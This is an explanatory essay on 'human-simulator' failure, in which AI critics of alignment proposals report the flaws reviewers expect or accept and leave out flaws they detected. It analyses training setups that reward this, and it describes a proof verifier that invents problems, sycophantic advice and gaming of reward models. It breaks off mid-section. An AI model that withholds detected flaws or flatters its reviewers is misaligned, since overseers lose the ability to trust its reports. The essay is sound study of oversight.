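# Human-simulator failure in AI critiques of alignment proposals

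## What are a direct translator and a human simulator?

In human-simulator failure, an AI model gives the answer a person would reach, even when its own processing has reached a different and better one. The term "human simulator" comes from a 2021 report on AI safety, whose main example is an AI system guarding a diamond. A model that reviews research could fail in the same way. Asked what is wrong with a plan for making AI safe, it might list the flaws its readers would expect or accept and leave out one it had detected.

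An alignment proposal is a written plan for a method, experiment or argument meant to make AI systems behave as intended. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a study that started from 93 research proposals people had written for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. A language model generated new proposals on similar questions, and experienced safety researchers scored the results. The researchers often disagreed, sometimes about how well a technique would work and sometimes because one of them had misread the text on first reading.

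Plans of this kind are hard to check because nobody can safely run the decisive test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute contrast this with work on making models more capable, where researchers train a model, measure it on a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers cannot release a very powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it misbehaves. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much the results prove. Bowkis and colleagues class such judgements as hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

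This is why researchers are interested in critics, AI models asked to find flaws in a piece of work. An early OpenAI project trained language models to write critiques of summaries, reasoning that models may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people systematically miss, so people need assistants that point the errors out. A 2022 essay by Jan Leike, *alignment mvp*, set the larger aim of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research. Researchers dispute whether judging such research is easier than doing it, but there is decent evidence that AI critics catch things people overlook. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, one system found 64 per cent of the pooled critical flaws in a set of papers, compared with 31 per cent for human reviews. These papers were not alignment proposals, and if the pool contains only flaws that at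 least one reviewer wrote down, a flaw that every reviewer left out doesn't lower anyone's score.

### The predictor and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has a camera and too many sensors and actuators for the owner to operate by hand, so an AI system operates them, using search to choose its actions. A trained model, the predictor, takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if those actions were taken. People judge a sample of these predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system carries out a sequence of actions whose video the second model rates highly.

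Many of the action sequences are far too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The video shows a diamond on its pedestal whether the sequence stops a thief or lets the thief swap in a fake. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the blog Astral Codex Ten's plain-language account of the report, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. More cameras would help somewhat, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might defeat them all and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

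They look for the missing information inside the predictor. To forecast correctly what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor's computation must somehow reflect the tampering. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is what a model's internal computation represents about a question, whether or not its answers state it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit that "latent" means hidden from the person asking. The model doesn't need a private source of data. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its laser-ranging data to a human operator, who sees every point but can't interpret them, while the drone's model infers the shapes of the objects ahead. Similarly, a critic and a reviewer could read the same proposal, and the critic could infer something from it that the reviewer can't.

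To get at the latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that draws on the computation the predictor uses to model what is happening. The reporter answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" An honest "no" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

### Should believe and would believe

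The report makes its two reporters precise by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Given the values of some variables, inference in the network yields probabilities for the rest. The two networks may describe the world with different variables. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

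A direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into the person's terms. It finds the point that holds the diamond, checks which of the person's options covers that location, and answers accordingly. A human simulator takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, and runs the person's own inference on them, ignoring the rest of what the predictor inferred. In the report's wording, the direct translator fills in what the human "should believe", while the human simulator fills in what the human "would believe" after seeing that video and those actions.

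Neither definition mentions a motive. A human simulator is the wrong procedure for turning videos into answers, but it need not intend to deceive anyone. A direct translator can also give wrong answers. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. A direct translator attached to a mistaken predictor is honest, but it repeats the predictor's mistake.

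### Why the scores tie

Developers would like to train the reporter on hard cases, but people would often mislabel them. The obvious plan is to train on easy cases instead, where a weak AI controls the actuators, any tampering it attempts is easy to spot, and people label only what they are sure of. Developers then hope the reporter keeps answering honestly when the cases get harder. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already understands the scene and translating that understanding might be the most natural way to answer.

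The trouble shows up when the two reporters answer the same question, "Is the diamond still in the room?", in three cases.

| Case | What the predictor represents | What a person concludes from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond in place | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | No | No |
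| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond gone | Diamond in place | No | Yes |

Training on easy questions uses cases like the top two rows, where the answers agree. Cases like the bottom row, where the answers differ, are the important ones, but they are missing from the training set because people cannot label them reliably.

For a training case *x*, let *t(x)* be the direct translator's answer and *h(x)* the answer a person reaches from the video and the actions. People write the labels, so the label is *h(x)*. Let a reporter's loss be the share of labels it fails to match. A perfect human simulator then has zero loss on any set of cases. The direct translator's loss is the share of cases in which *t(x)* differs from *h(x)*, which is also zero on questions that people can check correctly, assuming the predictor has them right too. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its loss,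 could produce either reporter, and the labels alone don't determine which.

If the people labelling 10,000 cases miss one skilful fake, they label the diamond as present when it is gone. The direct translator correctly answers "no" and is marked wrong, so its loss rises to 1 in 10,000. The human simulator reproduces the labellers' error, so its loss stays at zero. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a long list of answers marked right or wrong, one of them incorrectly. The rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" does.

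A model can learn a systematic labelling error, such as a person always being fooled by a good fake, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn. If some other feature of training favoured the direct translator, it would outweigh a small enough number of bad labels, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues leave labelling errors to an appendix. One remedy they suggest there is training an AI critic to point out ways in which a person's label might be wrong, so that people withhold judgement when they should. This is sensible, but it requires a critic that reports what it has detected.

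Friedl and colleagues have since proved formal versions of both halves of the argument. They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. Their first theorem shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its answers earn the best achievable score under every change in its environment. This is a demanding idealisation, and the certainty of the conclusion depends on it. The second theorem covers an evaluator that never errs in training but would err somewhere outside it. If the training method does not favour any robustly capable agent over another, it may still produce the evaluation simulator. In their example, a model is trained to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels that are all accurate. The model could learn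 to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and nobody could tell which until it was given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to see.

### What counts as a clear failure

A wrong answer alone does not show that a reporter is a human simulator, because the model may lack the relevant information or the question may be unclear. Christiano and colleagues therefore count a case as a counterexample to a training method only if it meets three conditions.

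The model must understand the question. The report suggests it is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. The model's answer must also be unambiguously wrong, which usually requires a question about something concrete and a situation that is a central example of its type. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs has clearly committed robbery, but the report sets aside puzzles such as a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place. For example, the predictor may forecast an intact-looking diamond *because* a fake will be there, while the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

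The last condition is the hardest to make precise, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge. They think they can work without one for now, because in the cases they study nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew. This assumption is easier to accept for a missing diamond than for a weak step in a research argument.

### A method built for the worst case

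The report is structured as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker." The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that method yields a bad reporter. The builder may try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. If the builder can't, they have to propose something new. The first proposal, training on easy questions, fails because it could produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues go on to try richer datasets and regularizers (penalties meant to make the bad reporter harder to learn), but find none that works in every case they can construct.

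The rules are deliberately strict. The report concedes that real models do not reason by tidy inference in a Bayes net, but a predictor *might* work that way at least in part, and a method that fails in that case is rejected, however unlikely the case is. Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for this. A method that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to find another. Simplified cases on paper also let them test many ideas in the time one experiment would take.

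A counterexample reached in this way shows that a training method can produce a human simulator, but not how often it will. The report says only that it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find, and allows that training on easy questions may work in practice, even for very capable systems. Christiano gave perhaps even odds that the problem has a worst-case solution.

Christiano and colleagues note that the problem applies almost unchanged to any system that has acquired some knowledge while being trained by gradient descent, even if no cameras or diamonds are involved. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a recent proposal for training language models, uses the same pair of reporters but replaces the owner watching the video with an evaluator who sees only part of the evidence.

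## What does the failure look like in an AI critic?

Christiano and colleagues wrote about a reporter attached to a predictor, so applying their picture to a critic of research plans means extending it. Most of its parts have counterparts. The text of the proposal corresponds to the video, because it is the evidence that both the critic and the reviewers can see. The latent knowledge is the critic's own assessment, meaning whatever its processing has worked out about which parts of the proposal are sound. The written critique is the report. The labels are the reviewers' judgements, whether they write critiques for the critic to imitate or mark its attempts as good or bad.

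A critic that is a direct translator explains each flaw it has detected in words the reviewers can follow. A human simulator predicts what the reviewers would think was wrong with the proposal and writes that instead. Both need a good model of the reviewers, since a translator has to know which terms they understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI able to predict events, the truth and people's judgements should find it fairly easy to point out where people are mistaken. So a critic's ability to predict its reviewers well is not in itself a bad sign.

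The closest published example to this case is in *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The post imagines a paper, perhaps written by an AI researcher, that claims to prove that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, cannot plan their way through certain tasks without writing out their reasoning. The accompanying code shows a small transformer failing at such a task when it has only meaningless filler text to work with. Someone then asks a model whether the paper is trustworthy. A human simulator answers yes, but the right answer is no, because a change to the positional encoding (the part of the network that tracks word order) would make the task solvable.

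The post also explains why a model might know this when reviewers don't. Language models are trained on many papers along with their peer reviews. A future model could learn what reviewers praise, what holds up years later, and where the two differ.

### Where the comparison strains

Better sensors might help the vault's owner, but a reviewer already has the whole proposal, so any advantage the critic has must come from inference. Christiano and colleagues describe a variation on the vault that fits this better than the stolen diamond. A human operator runs the building and tries to fool a human observer. The camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The observer, who sees the same video and actions, thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. If the operator explained the trick,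 the observer would understand it.

The same presumably often happens in research review, where anyone on the panel could follow an objection but nobody thought to look for it. Other flaws may be beyond the panel's understanding, like the attack in a later example from the same report, which exploits a fact about transistors that depends on physics people do not understand.

A second strain on the comparison is that the reporter in the vault answers a definite question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, while "What is wrong with this proposal?" is open-ended. A critique can therefore leave out a serious flaw without saying anything false. The omission becomes a false answer only when reviewers ask a closed question, such as whether any flaw would overturn the conclusion. The question about trustworthiness in the filler-text example is closed.

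The most serious difficulty is that Christiano and colleagues count a failure only when the answer is unambiguously wrong, and many objections to alignment work are matters of judgement. A reviewer may have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different model is scheming, and Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about such questions. Baig and colleagues had researchers talk through their disagreements about pairs of safety proposals and kept only the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence. Even so, they estimate that people agree on the better proposal 77 per cent of the time. Agreement about individual objections may be no higher. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) describe the OpenAI project on critiques of summaries. Their labellers agreed about 75 per cent of the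 time on which of two critiques was better, no more often than they agreed about the summaries.

A critic that leaves out a debatable objection has therefore not clearly failed. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone involved shares one model of the world. Real reviewers don't, so it is less clear whom a human simulator would simulate, though it would probably tend towards whoever supplied most of the labels. The failure is clear when the flaw is concrete enough that the reviewers would agree about it if they had all the facts.

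### An invented proposal

In this invented example, a team wants to check whether a particular language model, already in use, is being honest. The team plans to use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell whether a statement the model is producing is true. Annotators mark 2,000 statements as true or false, and the team trains the probe on their answers. The same annotators then mark 40 new statements, and the probe agrees with them on 38. The team concludes that the probe can tell when the model is saying something false.

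A critic might raise three objections:

- **Flaw A: there are too few test cases.** The probe scored 95 per cent, but with only 40 statements its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent. This flaw is real, and any reviewer who knows some statistics can see it.
- **Flaw B: the probe may track what the annotators believed, not what was true.** The annotators marked the test statements as well, so a probe that had learned their beliefs would score just as highly, and it would repeat their mistakes. This flaw is real too, but to see it a reviewer has to stop thinking about the score and ask where the answers came from.
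- **Objection C: the method will not scale to more powerful models.** People make this complaint about many alignment proposals, often with good reason. It does not apply here, because the team wants to check one existing model and claims nothing about others.

Flaw B is a realistic worry. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a probe can pick up the labelling choices of the people who built the dataset instead of the model's own representations. For example, a map can confirm that the city of Bissau is not in Congo without showing how the model classifies that sentence. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test of a related confusion, between what is true and what a user expects to hear. The researchers told a model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements went against expectations. Probes trained on one type of truth worked well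 on other types but did poorly on this test. A probe trained on all the types together did well, so the problem is avoidable, but a team has to test for it.

A critic that had detected flaw B and worked as a direct translator would write something like this:

> Forty test statements are too few to support the accuracy you report. A bigger problem is that the same annotators marked the training and test statements, so the probe may have learned what they believe. You could test this on statements they got wrong.

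Now suppose the reviewers wouldn't think of flaw B, and wouldn't be persuaded by it either, because the annotators seem careful and the proposal contains no data that would settle the matter. A human simulator that had detected the same flaw would write:

> Forty test statements are too few to support the accuracy you report. It is also unclear whether the method will scale to more powerful models, where honesty matters most.

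Both critiques make two points in the same confident tone, and most reviewers would probably find the second critique competent. But it omits a real flaw and adds a false one. The false one does further harm because the team might spend weeks testing larger models, which it never meant to check, while the problem with its labels remains unfixed.

Some evidence suggests that people let unsound objections through. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries, had other labellers look for flaws in them, and then asked the writers which critiques were valid. The writers accepted 73 per cent of the critiques when labellers worked alone and 71 per cent when they had help from an AI critic. They therefore judged more than a quarter unsound, although they may not be the fairest judges of objections to their own work. *ReviewGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting poor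 peer reviews, mentions that reviews by language models may rely on repetitive, template-like language. Objection C would fit that description, but a stock complaint is sometimes correct, so repetition alone doesn't show that a critic is simulating anyone.

### Expected flaws and accepted flaws

The critic reproduces human reviewers' responses, reporting flaws whether or not they are real. It may report expected flaws, which reviewers would raise unaided, or accepted flaws, which they would endorse once the critic had pointed them out.

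Saunders and colleagues collected data that could encourage either form. Their labellers wrote critiques of summaries, and the model learned to imitate these critiques. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained purely by imitation is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeller would have written. Labellers also marked which of 8 to 16 model-written critiques of each answer were valid and helpful. A critic that aimed for those marks could go well beyond what the labellers would have thought of. The paper gives the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People's labels for which code is secure cannot teach a model to avoid it, but a model might predict that people could confirm the vulnerability once they saw it, and so point it out.

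Christiano and colleagues make much the same point with the example of the vault with a hundred vulnerabilities. They imagine a reporter that reasons like an extremely thorough human observer who checks all hundred. It detects the operator's trick and answers correctly wherever human concepts are enough to reach the answer, so it fails only on something like the transistor attack. They still call this a human simulator, because it reports the best conclusion available in human terms and omits whatever else the predictor has computed.

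Small changes to the invented example show how the two forms differ. Suppose three of the 40 test statements also appeared among the 2,000 used for training. A critic that reports expected flaws would not mention the overlap, because nobody on the panel would have thought to compare the lists. A critic that reports accepted flaws would mention it, because anyone can confirm it in a few minutes. If the reviewers were instead wary enough to agree with flaw B as soon as they heard it, the second critic would report that flaw too, but the first still would not.

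A critic of the second kind could be very useful. When Saunders and colleagues gave labellers AI critiques of the misleading summaries, the labellers found the flaw the writer had intended 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent without help. This shows that a critic can tell people things they would have missed, although it does not show whether the model was simulating anyone.

Such a critic leaves out flaws that reviewers would reject or could not confirm, so its omissions should be concentrated among flaws that are hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues likewise argue that, in AI-written research, training on human approval discourages the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice. A comment under *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* predicts that critics rewarded for changing an overseer's mind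 will favour "human-simulation++ arguments". It adds that such a critic could find plenty of novel objections without using the knowledge that does not map neatly onto human concepts.

A critic that reports only the flaws it could persuade a reviewer to accept can still surprise the reviewer. A reviewer who keeps learning new things from the critic might reasonably infer that it is reporting everything it finds, but it would be leaving out any flaws the reviewer couldn't be persuaded to accept.

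### Other reasons a flaw goes missing

If a critique of the invented proposal mentions flaw A and not flaw B, the simplest explanation is that the critic never noticed flaw B. The critic then has no latent knowledge of flaw B, and more honest reporting would not help. This will often be the right explanation for current models. On the benchmark built by Baig and colleagues, where guessing would score about 50 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, cites earlier work in which reviews by language models concentrated on technical validity and largely overlooked novelty. Readers cannot tell from the reviews alone whether the models are unable to judge novelty or can judge it but leave it out.

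A critic may also detect that something is wrong but be unable to put it into words. Saunders and colleagues compare this to telling cats from dogs, which people do easily even though they struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat isn't of a dog. The discriminator-critique gap measures how much better a model is at telling good work from bad than at stating what is wrong. The gap can arise even when the model hasn't identified a particular flaw. For instance, a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be poor. Whether current models have knowledge they can't articulate is a separate, empirical question. A human simulator differs from such a critic because it could have written the sentence about the annotators. In practice the boundary between the two failures is likely to blur, because even a critic willing to report a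 flaw would struggle to express it if it represented the flaw in concepts people lack.

Flattery is easier to tell apart, at least in principle, because it is aimed at the author. A flattering critic would praise the probe's design and go easy on both real flaws. Reviews by language models seem to lean this way. Li (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, counted the distinct concepts mentioned in reviews from five models and in 6,495 expert reviews of 1,683 papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mentioned about 16 per cent more concepts than human reviewers when describing the strengths of good papers, and about 59 per cent fewer when describing weaknesses. The count rose by 50 per cent from good papers to weak ones in the human reviews, but by only 5.7 per cent in GPT-4o's.

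A human simulator is as harsh as the reviewers it imitates, even when that harshness is misplaced, as in objection C. Correcting for flattery could therefore make human simulation worse. *FLAWS* mentions OpenReviewer, a model that its developers fine-tuned to counter overly positive reviews and to match the critical ratings of human reviewers more closely. That is a sensible remedy for flattery, but matching human reviewers is also what a human simulator does. Flattery and human simulation are hardest to tell apart when the author is also the reviewer, as when a researcher asks a model to criticise her own plan and then rates the answer.

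A human simulator leaves out flaw B because its reviewers would not have raised or accepted it, whereas a deliberate saboteur would leave it out to get a bad proposal approved.

### Why it needs no hidden goal

Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", and a critic that has learned to predict its reviewers is likewise doing what it was trained to do.

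A critic could leave out flaw B without deciding to conceal it. Its processing might represent the doubt about the annotators because that doubt helps predict how the probe would do on fresh data. A separate part of its processing might link features of a text to objections that reviewers tend to like. For example, it might link small samples to flaw A and alignment methods in general to objection C. If training never strengthened a connection between the doubt about the annotators and the written critique, the critique would not mention flaw B. This is a guess about how a critic might work inside.

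*Training AI to do alignment research*, a fairly optimistic blog post, describes a similar failure in policy advice. An AI agent might learn far more than any person about whether to abolish the minimum wage, then tell politicians whatever fits the prevailing ideology. The post calls this sycophancy and notes that it is consistent with the agent's original training, which was to make its reasoning "appear reasonable to humans." The post still expresses hope that agents will report accurately as long as they are not "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they mostly do their work in earnest, as people do. A commenter objects that there are many messy cases between working in earnest and conniving. The objection looks right for critics, because a human simulator has no scheme to uncover and its work is good by the standard its reviewers apply.

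Bowkis and colleagues also consider failures without sabotage. They argue that seriously misleading research could get through review even if no agent were scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the plan they examine for automating alignment research, developers first confirm that their AI agents are not scheming. A human simulator could pass that check because it is not scheming, and still recommend the honesty probe with a request for more test cases.

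## Which training setups reward reporting what reviewers expect?

Developers can train a critic to copy critiques that people wrote. They can also reward it when reviewers approve of its points, when it gives a proposal the same score an expert gave, or when another AI model trained on human ratings scores its critiques highly. The right-hand column below is an inference from what behavior would earn the most reward in each setup, and real training doesn't always produce that behavior.

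| Training setup | What earns reward | Flaws it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human-written critiques | Writing what a reviewer would have written | Expected flaws |
| Reviewers' ratings of critiques | Points that reviewers approve of | Accepted flaws |
| Matching experts' verdicts or scores | The same overall score as the expert | Neither, because the reward ignores which flaws the critic names |
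| Scores from an AI model trained on human ratings | Points that the model predicts reviewers would approve of | Accepted flaws, plus any the model wrongly approves |

### Copying critiques that people wrote

In imitation training, developers show the model a piece of work with a human critique of it, and adjust the model to make the words of that critique more probable. The loss is lowest when the model's critiques vary as people's do. Suppose 2 in 100 reviewers of the honesty-probe proposal would notice flaw B, that the probe may have learned what the annotators believed. A perfect imitator would mention flaw B in about 2 critiques in 100, even if it detected the flaw every time. It would also make objection C, the misplaced complaint about scaling, as often as people do.

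Saunders and colleagues trained their critic of summaries by imitation. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods of training AI paper reviewers also amount to imitating human reviews. Their data suggest that an imitator would learn to make mostly points that are mistaken or minor. They split the human reviews of 989 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference into separate points, and added points written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A related model, GPT-5.4, then graded all 23,215 points, marking a point as sound if its premises were correct and as substantive if it raised a serious doubt about a main claim. People had written 62 per cent of the points but only 27 per cent of those that were both sound and substantive. That works out at about one in eight of the human points, compared with about half of the model-written ones.

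GPT-5.4 may have favoured a sibling model's work, but on a sample of 226 points, its grades agreed with those of three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A critic that copied the human reviewers perfectly would repeat their poor objections as well as their good ones.

Rewarding a critic for matching reference reviews can have a similar effect without any direct copying. Ryu and colleagues trained their critic by reinforcement learning, and part of the reward depended on whether AI judges found its points sound and substantive. When they replaced this part with credit for matching points on a reference list, the share of good points in the critic's reviews fell from 47 to 22 per cent. The list contained only points that GPT-5.4 had already approved, so a list of ordinary reviewers' comments would probably have done worse.

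### Rewarding the points that reviewers accept

Suppose the critic must file exactly two points about the honesty-probe proposal, and gets +1 for each one a reviewer accepts and −1 for each one the reviewer rejects. A point that reviewers accept with probability *p* has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Using invented acceptance rates, the expected rewards for the three points are as follows.

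| Point | Real flaw? | Acceptance rate | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: too few test cases | Yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B: the probe may track the annotators' beliefs | Yes | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| C: the method will not scale | No | 0.80 | 0.60 |

An honest critic files A and B, for an expected reward of 0.50. A human simulator files A and C, for an expected reward of 1.50. Both file A, so the difference of 2 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 1.00 comes entirely from the other point. In general, filing B earns more than filing C only if reviewers accept B more often. Whether a flaw is real affects the reward only if reviewers can tell.

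A critic that can choose how many points to file still leaves out flaw B. It gains from filing any point with an acceptance rate above one half, so it files only A and C. Even a critic that refused to make false objections would earn more by filing A alone, for 0.90, than by filing both A and B.

Changing the penalty for rejected points cannot make flaw B worth filing without also rewarding objection C. If the penalty is *k* instead of 1, a point's expected reward is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is positive for B only if *k* is below about 0.43, and lowering *k* that far also raises the expected reward for C. C's expected reward is negative only if *k* exceeds 4.

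However, the acceptance rates depend partly on how well the critic makes its case. Suppose the critic suggests testing the probe on statements that the annotators got wrong, and this raises the acceptance rate of B to 0.85. Filing A and B now earns 1.60, which is more than filing A and C earns. Ratings therefore reward a critic for reporting a detected flaw if it can make the flaw convincing, but they also reward it for arguing objection C more convincingly.

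The best-known critic trained on ratings is CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors compare several critiques of the same code and rate each on whether it left out any severe problem, whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. But a rater who hasn't thought of a flaw can't mark a critique down for leaving it out. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in most of the training code partly because contractors may struggle to check obscure claims and to spot important problems that critiques miss.

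CriticGPT was still useful. It caught more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Reviewers can easily confirm many bugs once someone has pointed them out, so they often accept critiques that report such bugs, but a doubt about what a probe has learned is harder to confirm.

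### Matching an expert's score

In *ReviewRL* (2025), part of the reviewing model's reward depends on how closely its rating of a paper matches the average human rating. *ProReviewer* (2026) also rewards agreement with human scores. In the second phase of training, it adds a reward from an AI judge for technical depth and for grounding comments in the paper, with twice the weight of the score reward. Both setups therefore also reward the text of a review, which a reward based only on the score would leave unsupervised.

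*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) documents what can go wrong when a critic's reward doesn't depend on whether the problems it lists are real. The paper describes a verifier, a model trained to read a proof, list its problems and score it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. If the verifier answered in the required format, its reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score and *s′* was the verifier's.

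This formula does not include the problems the verifier lists. If the mathematicians scored a proof 0.5 because it skips a step, a verifier that noticed the missing step but considered it fatal would score the proof 0 and earn a reward of 0.5. A verifier that scored the proof 0.5 but complained about an imaginary error elsewhere would earn the full reward of 1. Shao and colleagues noted that the verifier could score proofs correctly "while hallucinating non-existent issues".

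The researchers added a second check to discourage the verifier from inventing problems. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing problems lowered the reward. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so the score reward alone had evidently not favored the better analyses.

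An independent judge might have found a smaller improvement, because the meta-verifier supplied the grades and the verifier had been trained to score well with it. The starting grade of 0.85 also suggests that the loophole had not led the verifier to invent problems on a large scale. The second check is better at catching invented problems than missing ones, since a verifier can justify a score of 0 for a proof with two fatal gaps by naming only one of them.

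Rewarding a critic of alignment proposals for matching a panel's scores can also penalise it for finding a flaw the panel missed. Suppose a panel gives the honesty-probe proposal 0.5 because of flaw A, and nobody on the panel thinks of flaw B. A critic that detected flaw B and gave the proposal 0 would lose half its reward. The reward doesn't favour expected or accepted flaws in the text of the critique, but it does favour a human simulator's score.

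Two teams at the Chinese company Alibaba have studied what happens to a model's reasons when developers reward only its verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick the better of two AI responses and rewarded them for agreeing with people's choices. They then measured what proportion of the specific reasons people had given also appeared among the models' reasons. It fell from 25 to 21 per cent during training, and from 24 to 17 per cent on creative writing, which the training had not covered. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. The models also relied more on remarks such as "the code has a logical error", without saying where the error was. Like objection C, such remarks are appealing because they fit many cases and can be made without checking anything.

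In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when models chose between two responses, correct verdicts often came with flawed critiques. This happened 26 per cent of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a small open model. In mathematics, correct answers rarely came with bad reasoning. The results differ because a model can often guess the right verdict when there are only two options.

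Both teams judged a model's reasons by their similarity to the reasons people gave, so naming a real flaw that people had overlooked would count against the model. Their remedies add a reward for this similarity. The model's reward then depends on which flaws it names, but it favors the flaws people expect.

Rewarding critiques for resembling people's main criticisms is still reasonable for everyday tasks. In a small test with 49 hand-checked examples, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that this similarity distinguished correct critiques from incorrect ones 92 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the critiques directly. People's criticisms of chatbot answers are mostly right, so critiques that imitate them are likely to be right too. This is much less certain for alignment proposals, where reviewers may all miss the same flaw.

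### Reward from a model of the reviewers

Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings and use it to score the critic's attempts. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT this way. In the arithmetic above, the reward model's prediction replaces the true acceptance rate. If the prediction is accurate, training still favors A and C.

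A reward model can also narrow what counts as quality. *REMOR* (2025), which describes a model that writes peer reviews, combined several measures of quality into one reward, using the weights that best predicted people's preferences. Measures that didn't improve the prediction got a weight of 0.01. A critic trained on this reward would earn almost nothing for doing well on anything that people's preferences didn't reflect.

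The critic can also learn to write points that the reward model tends to score highly. When Ryu and colleagues trained their critic against AI judges, the share of its points containing the phrase "can you" rose from zero to 72 per cent, usually in a request for more evidence. Points with this phrase were 15.5 percentage points more likely to count as sound. The researchers leave the cause of the change to future work, but one plausible reason is that a request for evidence is hard to call false. Their main judge of soundness was trained on GPT-5.4's grades, not people's, but a critic could adapt to a model of human reviewers in the same way.

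Review quality depends heavily on how good the judge is. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the training with a soundness judge whose verdicts barely correlated with GPT-5.4's, the share of good points in the reviews fell from 47 to 20 per cent.

A reward model might also judge objections better than the people it learned from. If it learned to approve objections that are valid rather than merely convincing, it would score flaw B highly, and the critic would have an incentive to report it. Christiano and colleagues' argument about labelling errors is a reason to doubt this, but the question is empirical, and some of the evidence is encouraging.

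### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor's mistakes?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of the human. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

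Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

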